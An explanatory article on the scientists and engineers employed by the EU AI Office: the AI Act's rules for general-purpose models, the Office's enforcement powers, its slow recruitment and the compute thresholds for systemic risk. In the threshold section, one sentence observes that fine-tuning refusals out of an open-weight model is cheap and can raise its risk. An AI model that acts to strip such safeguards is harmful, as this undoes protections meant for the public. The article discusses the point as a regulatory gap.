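# Technical staff in AI regulators

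## The AI Act, its regulator and the work that needs technologists

Technical staff in AI regulators are the scientists and engineers whom public authorities employ to help apply laws on artificial intelligence. The main group works at the AI Office of the European Commission, the European Union's executive. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to investigate and fine the companies behind general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models that run chatbots and coding agents. Much of that job is ordinary legal work with deadlines and documents. The rest depends on questions that nobody can answer from the statute alone, such as how dangerous a model's abilities are or whether a company has tested them properly.

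### Systems, models and systemic risk

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of its text concerns AI systems, meaning finished products and services, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists four levels of risk for them. The top level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and "nudification" apps that make intimate images of people without their consent. The ban on those apps starts on 2 December 2026, later than the other eight bans. The second level covers high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams, and the makers of these systems will have to meet detailed requirements. The law imposes labelling duties for chatbots and deepfakes, and none for most other systems.

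The Act deals with models in a separate chapter. According to the European Commission's Q&A on the Act, a model is a component that becomes a system only when somebody adds further parts, such as a user interface. The legal definition, reproduced on the *Article 55* page of the non-profit Future of Life Institute's annotated copy of the Act, describes a general-purpose AI model (GPAI model) as one that "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can go into many different products. It excludes models that are still in research or prototyping and not yet on the market.

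The provider is the company or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. A firm that fine-tunes somebody else's model, training it further for its own purposes, becomes a provider only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If a bank adapts a model for customer service, the provider's duties would normally stay with the company that made the model.

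Who gets the heavier duties depends on systemic risk, which the law defines as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through whatever people build on the model. The European Commission describes systemic risk more simply as large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from others with an equivalent impact, so the set of models covered changes as the technology advances. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) gives examples including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

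Systemic risk is distinct from "high risk", which depends on how an AI system is used. A small model that ranks job applicants is part of a high-risk system but poses no systemic risk in the legal sense. A frontier model can pose systemic risk whatever product it is used in.

### What providers must do

The European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out the duties of every GPAI provider. The provider must keep technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content using the AI Office's template. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, and make its weights and other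 key details public, are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds four duties:

- evaluate the model with protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
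- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with an adequate level of cybersecurity.

A provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the test for high-impact capabilities, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it, according to the text of Article 52 reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman.

Providers may rely on a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet these duties until a harmonised standard exists. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission judges whether they are adequate.

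### What makes a regulator

The AI Office is a regulator because it can demand information from unwilling companies, require them to make changes and have the Commission fine them. Under *Article 91* of the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act, the Commission may demand a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Under *Article 92*, the Office may evaluate the model itself, either because the documents were insufficient or to investigate systemic risk, and the Commission may ask for access to the model through an API (an interface through which software queries it) or for the source code. Under *Article 93*, the Commission may request that a provider comply, mitigate a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

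Under *Article 101*, also in the European Commission's text, a provider that intentionally or negligently ignores such a request faces the same fine as one that breaks the underlying rules, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million. A start-up with a turnover of €20 million could therefore in principle be fined most of a year's revenue, though the Commission has to keep fines proportionate. The 7% ceiling given in some press reports applies to the banned practices, for which the maximum is 7% or €35 million, according to the compliance vendor Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement* summary.

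An AI safety institute may run many of the same tests, but it has none of these powers. The Future of Life Institute's *Why work at the EU AI Office?* page contrasts the AI Office, which can compel a provider to take corrective measures, with the American and British institutes, which cannot. An institute that finds a dangerous ability in a model can warn the company or publish the result, but if the company does nothing, the institute can take no further action itself.

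Standards bodies write specifications, including harmonised standards, which are European standards adopted at the Commission's request. A provider that follows a harmonised standard gains a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume it meets the duties the standard covers. But a standards body cannot inspect a company's files or punish it for ignoring the standard.

The AI Office differs from a safety institute or a standards body in its powers, since its activities overlap with theirs. According to the European Commission's *European AI Office* page, its staff develop benchmarks and evaluation methods, as a safety institute would, and draw up codes of practice, which look much like standards. The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the Office and national authorities, is harder to classify. It can send a "qualified alert" about a model, which may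 lead to an evaluation, and it can ask the Commission to demand information from a provider on its behalf. But the Commission issues the demand and any fine, so the panel is an adviser, though one with unusually good access.

Strictly speaking, the AI Office is not a separate regulator either. The Act defines it as a function of the Commission, and any reference to the Office legally counts as a reference to the Commission. The Office has no legal personality, and the Commission imposes the fines on model providers.

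### Duties first, powers later

The rules took effect in stages, and for one year GPAI providers had duties that the AI Office could not enforce. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Office spent that year supporting implementation, receiving information from providers and holding "technical compliance dialogues" with them.

| Date | What happened or is due |
|---|---|
| 24 January 2024 | A Commission decision provides for the AI Office |
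| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans start to apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties start for GPAI models that reach the market from this date |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers over GPAI providers begin |
| 2 August 2027 | Providers of GPAI models from before August 2025 must comply |
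| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules start for listed uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start for AI in regulated products |

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, postponed them. It was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which reproduces the text that Parliament adopted that June, gives the lawmakers' stated reasons for the delay, which were that the technical standards and the national authorities that would have supervised compliance were late. The duties of model providers kept their original timetable.

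### What the Omnibus added

The Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules but gave the AI Office more to supervise. The Office could already monitor an AI system if the same provider had made both the system and its underlying general-purpose model, as the older wording on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75* page shows. It now has exclusive competence over such systems, including those where the two developers belong to the same corporate group. The same applies to AI systems that form part of the very large online platforms and search engines designated under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) lists the exceptions for same-provider systems, which include AI in regulated products, certain high-risk systems, and systems for law enforcement, border management and the courts.

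If a start-up uses another company's model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, the model's provider answers to the AI Office and the start-up answers to a national market surveillance authority, the body that checks AI systems in its own country. If the model's developer sells the same tool itself, the AI Office supervises both the model and the tool.

This remit gives the Office more forceful powers than it has over models. Its officials may enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. The Office can order a company to give access to a system and explain it, make a company's commitments binding, and impose periodic payments of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until the company complies. When a national authority asks it to look into a system, it has four months to say whether it will act. It is also responsible for checking certain high-risk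 systems before they reach the market, although the Commission must hand that testing to notified bodies, which are designated outside assessors.

All of this applies to AI systems. The new articles do not extend on-site inspection to the supervision of models themselves, which the Commission still carries out under Articles 91 to 93. Fines for systems follow the Act's general scale, so the AI Office can now impose fines up to the 7% ceiling if a system under its supervision breaks one of the bans.

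Parliament and the Council recognised that this work would need staff. A recital, part of the law's explanatory preamble, calls for "a sufficient number of permanent personnel with in-depth competences and technical expertise". The binding article requires only adequate resources, "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", and does not mention technical staff.

### The Office and its units

The AI Office grew out of an existing part of the Commission. Kroet (2024) reported for Euronews on 29 May that Lucilla Sioli, an EU official since 1997, would lead it and that it would have five departments. It sits within DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital technology, where its units are numbered from A.1 upwards, according to the law firm CMS.

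Two of them matter most for enforcement. According to the description EUbusiness carried at the launch, Regulation and Compliance (A.2) coordinates the uniform application of the AI Act across the EU, contributes to investigations of possible infringements and administers sanctions. AI Safety (A.3) identifies the systemic risks of very capable general-purpose models. It has roughly 40 of the Office's 140 staff, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. A case against a model provider needs both units, although the division appears to put lawyers in one and engineers in the other. A.2 cannot argue an infringement that depends on a model's abilities without evidence about those abilities.

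Of the other units, Excellence in AI and Robotics (A.1) deals with research and development, while AI Innovation and Policy Coordination (A.4) and AI for Societal Good (A.5) largely promote the technology's use. A sixth unit, AI in Health and Life Science, was added within about a year. The Office also has a Lead Scientific Adviser and an adviser for international affairs. Because its mandate is both to promote AI in Europe and to police it, the Office's total headcount is a poor guide to how many people do the policing.

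### Where the law runs out

Regulators can enforce many of the AI Act's rules on models without an engineer. A lawyer can check whether a provider published its training summary or whether a notification arrived within two weeks.

Classifying models already requires technical judgement. Under *Article 51*, a model poses systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which the European Commission must judge with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". A model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, exceeds a threshold. But the Commission may also designate a model below that threshold, and it needs people who can tell when better algorithms or hardware have made the thresholds obsolete, because it must then amend them.

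A company that notifies the Commission of a highly capable model can argue at the same time that the model's specific characteristics keep it from posing a systemic risk (EY, 2025). The Commission then has to decide whether the argument is sufficiently substantiated. If the company submits test results that show no dangerous abilities, the model may lack those abilities, or the testers may not have tried very hard to find them. Judging which explanation is right takes someone who has run such tests.

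The heavier duties contain many similar terms. An evaluation must reflect the "state of the art", and cybersecurity must be "adequate". Neither term has a fixed meaning, and an evaluation that counted as thorough in 2024 may be a poor one now. The ban on nudification apps also covers systems never meant for that purpose, if generating such images is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. To apply that test to an image generator, an official has to try to get around its filters, record how often this works, and know what filters other companies have built.

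The Commission's gravest decision depends directly on technical work. Under Article 93, it can order a provider to mitigate a systemic risk only if the Commission's own evaluation of the model has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". If the provider refuses and the Commission fines it, the Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The evaluation may therefore have to hold up in court, with the company's own researchers looking for flaws in it.

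## How the AI Office recruited technologists from 2024 to 2026

The AI Office calls the people who would run such an evaluation technology specialists. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a call for applicants that closed on 8 September 2026, describes the job most fully. Technology specialists develop tools and benchmarks for measuring the capabilities, reach and systemic risks of general-purpose models, and run the evaluations. They work with lawyers on case teams that investigate suspected infringements, sometimes jointly with national authorities. They also monitor the market for new risks, deal with companies and researchers, and help write the Office's enforcement procedures.

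The Commission invited ten kinds of specialist to apply:

- machine learning, including the training of large models and AI agents;
- software engineering for complex AI systems;
- sociotechnical research, such as experiments and surveys on how AI affects society;
- security, including the protection of model weights and the study of AI-enabled cyberattacks;
- AI safety, including model evaluation, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend);
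- technical project management;
- auditing and compliance;
- particular risk areas, such as loss of control, biological weapons or harmful manipulation;
- infrastructure, meaning chips, data centres and their supply chains;
- forecasting and quantitative analysis, including the economics of AI.

The title "technology specialist" covers many people who aren't programmers, such as social scientists who design surveys and economists who model how companies respond to regulation. This breadth suits the law, since the person who can judge a company's cybersecurity is rarely the person who can judge whether a model would help somebody make a pathogen. But it also means that the number of technology specialists doesn't show how many of them could test a frontier model.

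### Who can apply, and how

Applicants must be EU citizens and have met any military service obligations. They also need thorough knowledge of one official EU language and satisfactory knowledge of a second, so an Irish engineer who speaks only English is ineligible. The European Commission's *Make a difference* (2026), a notice for a legal officer on the same type of contract, sets these levels at C1 and B2 on the common European scale, roughly fluent and upper intermediate.

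In March 2024, the Commission required technologists applying to the AI Office to have a master's degree in a relevant subject and at least a year of technical work, according to the Future of Life Institute's notice of that call. In the 2026 call, it required no particular degree or minimum experience for technology specialists, though contract staff at this level need at least three years of completed university studies. Legal officers applying under the 2026 call needed a law degree and two or three years of relevant practice.

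Candidates apply to the AI Office in general, not for a particular job. They register in the database of EPSO, the EU's personnel selection office, and fill in a separate form for the AI Office. When a position opens, officials search the forms for the best matches. They may then invite a candidate to an interview or to the CAST, a set of computer-based multiple-choice tests that every contract agent has to pass. The Commission does not have to hire candidates who pass. Successful candidates still have to produce their documents, see a Commission doctor and complete nine months of probation.

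Conflict-of-interest rules also apply to the post. The Commission mentions them in one sentence of the call and does not explain what applicants would have to do if they own shares in an AI company or have just left one.

### Contract agents, temporary agents and officials

Technology specialists are normally contract agents. Their first contract lasts one year, and the Commission can extend it to six years in total. Their legal category is contract staff "for auxiliary tasks", although their findings could lead to a model's withdrawal from the European market. The Commission uses such contracts to add staff in specialised fields where it has too few officials.

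Legal officers have the same contract, function group and selection procedure as technology specialists, but different training. The technology specialist helps to establish the facts of a case, and the legal officer advises on procedure and on whether those facts amount to an infringement. The 2026 call also covered operations specialists, who track correspondence and deadlines with each provider, and paralegals, who manage the case files.

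Temporary agents fill vacant positions for a set period or carry out highly specialised tasks, but permanent officials have priority over them. When the AI Office advertised for a team leader in 2025, the Commission first published the post internally and notified "laureates", people who have passed an EU recruitment competition. According to the European Commission's *Make a difference* (2025), the notice for outside applicants, the Commission would hire a temporary agent only if no one from either group was the best fit.

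| Category | Example at the AI Office | Length | Way in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract agent | Technology specialist, legal officer | One year, extendable to six in total | EPSO database, CAST and interview |
| Temporary agent | Team leader | One to three years, plus one extension of up to two | Direct application, behind officials and laureates |
| Seconded national expert | Technology specialist, legal officer | One year, extendable up to four | Through a member state's representation in Brussels |
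| Permanent official | Team leader, if an official fits the post best | No fixed end | Usually an EU competition |

Not all of the technology specialists are contract agents. The European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile* describes Luca Massarelli, a technology specialist who has worked in academic research and national cyber defence, as a seconded national expert, meaning someone whom a member state lends to the Commission. The Commission listed the team leader's post under "Information Technology", and the person appointed would supervise technical experts, but candidates needed a master's degree in law and at least five years of legal experience.

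The short contracts are also hard to reconcile with the Digital Omnibus, whose recital on staffing calls for permanent personnel with technical expertise. The law entered into force the same summer the Commission was advertising one-year contracts.

### The first recruits

The Commission began hiring technologists on 7 March 2024, six days before Parliament approved the AI Act, when it opened one call for technology specialists and another for administrative assistants. ERA Portal Austria's *European AI Office seeks technology specialists* (2024) lists the intended recruits as research scientists, computer scientists, software and data engineers, hardware specialists and other technical staff. Experience of testing models was an advantage but not a requirement. By 2026, the Commission treated model evaluation as part of a separate specialism and named particular dangers it wanted applicants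 to understand.

Applicants had less than three weeks to apply before the 27 March deadline. The Future of Life Institute expected interviews to run from late spring to autumn, and Kroet reported that the first recruits might start in the autumn.

Meanwhile the Commission also sought staff on secondment. On 14 May 2024, Charalambous (2024), a head of unit in its personnel department, wrote to the member states' ambassadors asking for 20 national experts to join the AI Office: six technology specialists, seven legal officers and seven policy specialists. Candidates had until 25 July to apply, and could do so only through their country's permanent representation, its diplomatic mission to the EU. Secondment gave the Office access to people already working for national governments, such as cyber defence staff, but few engineers at private companies would have seen the offer.

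The Commission recruited 27 technology specialists from two rounds in March and July 2024, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (autumn 2025). The July round was probably the request for national experts, because the only earlier call for technology specialists listed in the European Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds*, a news release from December 2024, is the one from March. If so, as many as six of the 27 were on loan from national administrations.

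Some of the recruits had strong credentials. Jan Brauner, a researcher from the University of Oxford and the American research institute RAND, was the first member of the AI Safety unit. Simon Möller came from Google. Friederike Grosse-Holz came from the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing advanced models, and had a background in both biology and AI safety. Her CPDP conference biography, *Friederike Grosse-Holz*, lists her as Lead of AI Safety, a different job from head of the AI Safety unit.

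Non-profits concerned about catastrophic risks from AI did some of the advertising. In June 2024 the Future of Life Institute published a long case for joining the Office that promised "ample opportunities" to develop a career and take on leadership roles. *European Union, AI Office*, a page on the 80,000 Hours careers site, presents the Office as one of the places where people could help artificial general intelligence go well. This advertising probably helped reach safety researchers who would never have looked at an EU jobs portal. The promise of a career was hard to reconcile with a six-year limit and with selection rules that favour existing officials for senior posts.

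### From the lawyers to the 2026 call

In December 2024 the Commission opened calls for legal and policy officers, which it called social science profiles. It was still working through the applications for technology specialists from March, nine months earlier, which was slow for an office that had to help prepare a code of practice by the following spring.

The team leader's post, in unit A.2 (Regulation and Compliance), followed in May 2025. It covered technical requirements for high-risk systems and the overlap between the AI Act and product safety law. Transformer reported that the Office had more than 125 staff by that autumn and planned to add 35 by the end of the year. In November, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* that the Office planned to add another 53 people to handle the wider powers the Omnibus would bring.

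The 2026 call is for the next group of hires, which the Commission estimates will be about 40 contract agents during 2027. All of them will work on enforcement, mainly in the AI Safety unit and unit A.2. They will include lawyers, operations staff and paralegals, and the Commission hasn't said how many will be technologists. Someone who applied in summer 2026 could wait a year or more for a job. The jobs depend on the EU's 2027 budget and its long-term budget for 2028 to 2034, and the Commission has reserved the right to postpone or cancel the recruitment.

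### The vacancies at the top

The AI Office opened without a head of its AI Safety unit or a lead scientific adviser, the two people who were supposed to lead its technical work. By June 2024 it had filled every other leadership position, and Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024) gave the summer as the earliest date for announcing these two appointments.

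Table.Media's *Executive Moves* (2024) relayed a report by the news outlet Contexte that Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members of the European Parliament who had led its work on the AI Act, would head the safety unit. He did not take the job, and the unit, which is responsible for the most capable models, had no permanent head until the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse in December 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). By then the post had been empty for about a year and a half, including the entire drafting of the code of practice and the first months after model providers' duties began to apply in August 2025.

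Delescluse had worked in digital policy for two decades, a respectable background for running a Commission unit, whose head has to get decisions through other departments and defend a budget. The job of scientific adviser became more important because Delescluse did not have a background in machine learning.

The post of lead scientific adviser stayed vacant even longer. The Commission first looked for an adviser among its own staff, according to MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser*. Petropoulos and Reddel criticised this decision in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, which they wrote for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, more than 100 days after the Office's launch. They argued that the EU institutions were very unlikely to employ a suitable scientist already, and that the Office would struggle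 to attract other scientists without a respected one at the top. They also mentioned a suspicion that the Commission's rules might prevent it from looking outside.

The rules allowed the Commission to recruit a lead scientific adviser from outside. It advertised the post publicly from 15 November to 13 December 2024, as a temporary agent's position at grade AD13, according to the European Commission's *Lead Scientific Adviser for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The internal search may have been the normal first step, since officials have priority over outsiders, but it took several months that the Office could not easily spare.

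The Commission publicly advertised the post of lead scientific advisor and received "dozens of applications", but a senior official at the AI Office said in May 2025 that recruitment was still going on, Kroet reported in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*. The post went to Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, in summer 2026, more than a year and a half after the application deadline and around the time that the AI Office gained its enforcement powers.

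Abate works on verification and control, which means proving that a system will behave as required or designing it so that it does. He studies systems with random behaviour, including autonomous ones. According to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*, he will support the scientific assessment of general-purpose models and the Office's work on testing and evaluation. Researchers mostly evaluate large language models by sampling their behaviour, since nobody can yet prove much about how such a model will act. Abate's background in proof may help him recognise how little a favourable test result establishes.

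### Why hiring took so long

The most common explanation is low pay. Transformer found salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000 in the Office's job advertisements, with little tax to pay, because EU staff pay a tax to the institutions themselves. The Future of Life Institute calculated that, under the 2024 call, a specialist with two years of experience who moved to Brussels with a partner would take home about €4,180 a month. With more than five years of experience, the figure rose to €4,670, and with two small children as well, to €6,170. The children added about three times as much as the extra experience, which is a sensible way to support families but doesn't help the Office compete for engineers.

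Technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that the Commission's salaries would be good in almost any other sector but could not compete in AI. Managers can do little to improve an offer. For the team leader's post, they could cite labour market conditions to start a temporary agent at grade AD6 or AD7 instead of AD5, but AD8 was possible only in "very exceptional circumstances".

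Pay probably kept many of the best candidates from applying to the AI Office, but it doesn't explain why the Commission took so long to choose among those who did. No government matches what the AI companies pay, yet some have hired faster than the Commission. The AI Office also managed to recruit from Google, and dozens of people wanted the adviser's job at the advertised grade.

The citizenship rule is easier to assess, because it is absolute for contract agents. It excludes anyone with only a British, American, Canadian, Indian or Chinese passport, and so a large part of the world's AI researchers. The rule is more flexible for senior posts. The Commission has said that EU institutions may employ non-EU nationals under certain conditions, and in 2023 it chose Fiona Scott Morton, an American, as chief competition economist. She withdrew after a political backlash that included criticism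 from the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The Commission said it would prefer a European as scientific adviser to the AI Office, and the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* lists Abate as Italian. The same list of outside experts includes a researcher from Egypt, so the EU can take advice from people the AI Office could not hire as technology specialists.

National balance looks like a weaker explanation. In its 2026 notice for a legal officer, the Commission encouraged applicants from 14 under-represented countries, including Germany, Poland and the Netherlands, but said it would recruit on merit and reserve no posts for any nationality. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that he knew of no hard rule and suspected "an implicit political desire" for a mixed staff. Such a desire could well affect the choice of a head of unit, whose nationality governments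 notice, but it seems less likely to delay the appointment of a junior engineer, especially when the list includes more than half of the member states.

The evidence is strongest that the procedure was slow, because the dates are public. The Commission opened its first call in March 2024 and was still recruiting from it in December. Risto Uuk, head of EU policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that some candidates took other jobs while they waited. Uuk is not a neutral witness, because his institute campaigns for stricter control of AI and gives money to Transformer's publisher, which disclosed the link. But one would expect such losses, since an engineer with a competing offer has to answer it within weeks, and the strongest candidates are the most likely to have one.

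Some of the delay comes from protections a public employer owes applicants. The EPSO database and the CAST are meant to give everyone equal access to jobs and make favouritism harder. The Commission could shorten the process without giving up these protections, for instance by testing promising candidates before a vacancy arises instead of afterwards.

Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the European think tank Interface, put more weight on the shortage of people. She told Transformer that the pool of AI experts with European nationality is very small, and that many of them leave for the United States or choose to live in London, Paris or Amsterdam instead of Brussels. The Commission also described a lack of IT security and AI experts across the EU's institutions in its proposal for the 2028 to 2034 budget, and asked for 2,500 additional full-time posts of all kinds in the first three years, according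 to heise online's *Commission calls for 2.500 additional ICT specialists for the EU*.

Even so, Brauner, Grosse-Holz and Abate all came from institutions in Britain. The Office can recruit Europeans who have gone abroad, but somebody has to persuade each of them to move, often for a one-year contract. The length of that first contract gets less attention than pay, but it may deter the same people. A researcher with a permanent job and a family would have to give up the job before knowing whether the Commission would renew the contract.

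### Comparison with the UK AI Security Institute

The British institute is the obvious comparison because it recruits from the same small pool and also pays its staff from public funds. It launched in November 2023, less than three months before the Commission decided to create the AI Office. By August 2025 it had around 250 employees, about 90 of them technical. That autumn, the AI Office had about half as many people in total. Agence Europe reported in June 2026 that most of the 40 or so people in the AI Office's AI Safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Other units employ technologists too, but the British institute clearly had many more technical staff.

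The British institute hired well-known researchers early, including Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. According to Petropoulos and Reddel, it took less than three months to recruit people with more than 50 years of combined experience at leading AI companies. They noted that the American institute was similarly quick to hire Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as its head of AI safety.

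Several of the AI Office's obstacles were smaller for the institute in London. It can hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles, and it can pay more than the usual civil service rates. The government also freed it from much of the normal bureaucracy, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, compared it to a start-up inside government. Transformer, using figures from the Centre for Future Generations, put the institute's initial funding at £100 million, compared with €46.5 million for the AI Office. London already has a large AI industry, so many recruits can join without moving.

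Because there were so many differences at once, nobody can say how much each contributed. If the Commission could copy only one, speed would be a good choice, because it would not require new treaties, new salary scales or a different city. Citizenship might matter more in the long run, but the Scott Morton affair suggests that governments would resist any change for people who help investigate American companies.

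The institute can devote itself to studying advanced AI, while the AI Office has a law to enforce and needs lawyers, case managers and people who can negotiate with 27 governments. A smaller share of its staff would therefore need to be technologists even if hiring were easy. The law may also help the office recruit researchers who want companies to act on test results, because the office can compel companies to do so.

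### Who leaves

At least two AI Office staff members moved to the British institute during 2025, according to Transformer, which relied on public LinkedIn profiles. Bertuzzi mentioned another departure that December, one senior enough to lead to further leadership changes. Two or three known cases are too few to establish high turnover. But the moves to London are informative about the AI Office as an employer, because those people stayed in government work on AI and chose to do it elsewhere. Staff also moved from the British institute to the AI Office, as Grosse-Holz did.

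The UK's AI Security Institute has also lost senior staff. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving called the institute his favourite job so far and praised how seriously his colleagues took AI, but said he was leaving for family reasons. He planned to return to the San Francisco Bay Area and start a non-profit for alignment research. In August 2026 the institute's interim director, Adam Beaumont, returned to an earlier position at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. His successor, Henry de Zoete, is a technology founder and long-standing government adviser who helped set up the institute, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Like the AI Office's safety unit, the institute is now led by someone whose main experience is in government and business, not AI research.

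The six-year limit on contract agents is a further problem for the AI Office, and good management can't solve it. An agent who started in autumn 2024 will reach the limit in autumn 2030, probably with more experience of supervising frontier models than almost anyone else in Europe. To keep that person, the Commission will have to find them a different kind of post, and they would have to compete with permanent officials for most of those.

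## Turning a measurement into a legal threshold

A technology specialist and a legal officer on the same case team can interpret the same instruction differently. *MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "assess robustness". An engineer will look for a benchmark and a numerical pass mark, while a lawyer will turn to Article 15 of the AI Act, which covers the robustness of high-risk systems, and think about obligations and the state of the art. Neither can easily check whether the other has done the job properly. One of the paper's authors works at the AI Office, so the concern presumably has some basis in practice.

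Suppose the engineer reports that a system keeps 94% of its accuracy when testers add typing errors to its inputs. Even if the measurement is sound, the lawyer can't use it without knowing whether 94% is enough, whether typing errors are the right thing to test, and whether the company would get the same figure. Buscemi and colleagues point out that robustness, bias, accuracy and explainability have many metrics, with no agreement on which score amounts to compliance.

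Scientists can report a measurement as a range, argue about the method and publish a better one next year. A regulator has to decide whether a particular company has a particular legal duty, so it needs an exact threshold. The company must be able to apply the method on its own, and officials must be able to repeat it and get roughly the same answer. Otherwise, every case will turn into a dispute about measurement. The method must also stay reliable when companies have a financial reason to fall on one side of the threshold.

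In *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) describe three levels of detail: the legislation, the standards and guidance beneath it, and the technical tests. They argue that some legal uncertainty is useful because companies and regulators work out what a term means by trying to apply it, and that fixing the meaning too early cuts this learning short. For deciding which models carry systemic risk, EU lawmakers took the opposite approach and wrote a number into the statute.

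### The three compute thresholds

The AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) in total. The European Commission was still giving this figure in April 2026. To change it, the Commission has to adopt a delegated act, a form of secondary law.

Two more numbers come from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025). The guidelines don't bind companies, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them. The Commission's web page for the guidelines, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, listed no later version in May 2026.

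| Training compute | What it indicates | Status |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^23 FLOP, if the model generates language, or images or video from text | The model is a GPAI model | Indicator in the guidelines |
| More than a third of the original model's training compute | A company that modifies the model becomes a provider | Indicator in the guidelines |
| More than 10^25 FLOP | The model has high-impact capabilities | Presumption in the Act, open to rebuttal |

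The Commission based its lowest threshold on a recital in the Act that describes models with at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a large amount of training data. It took eight models of roughly that size and calculated their training compute, which ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23. Its draft had proposed 10^22, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure after dropping from its examples several smaller models that universities and non-profits had trained purely for research.

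Size and training compute are also only loosely related among those eight models. One with 3.8 billion parameters took fewer than 10^23 floating-point operations to train, while another with only 600 million took more because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words).

The Commission treats 10^23 FLOP only as a strong hint that a model is a GPAI model. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP passes both parts of the test, because it exceeds the threshold and generates text, but it does only one job, so it is not a GPAI model. A model below the threshold is a GPAI model if it can do many different things. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson called the criterion fairly straightforward. The article, using figures from the research group Epoch AI, reported at least 201 models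 above 10^23 FLOP.

Under the one-third rule, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. The Commission made the threshold relative because training on the same data takes more operations on a larger model, so a fixed number would have caught small changes to large models. Under the guidelines, later training by the original developer never creates a new model, however much compute it uses.

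When a modifier crosses the threshold, most of its duties cover only the modification. But if the original model carried systemic risk, the modified version does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet the heavier duties.

This rule is weak because a modification that uses little compute can change a model's risk more than one that uses a lot. Fine-tuning the refusals out of a model with public weights takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it, and may change the risk more than months of extra training on legal documents would. The Commission's underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so it could in principle treat whoever removed the refusals as a provider, even if the compute threshold alone would suggest they had no obligations.

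### The Joint Research Centre

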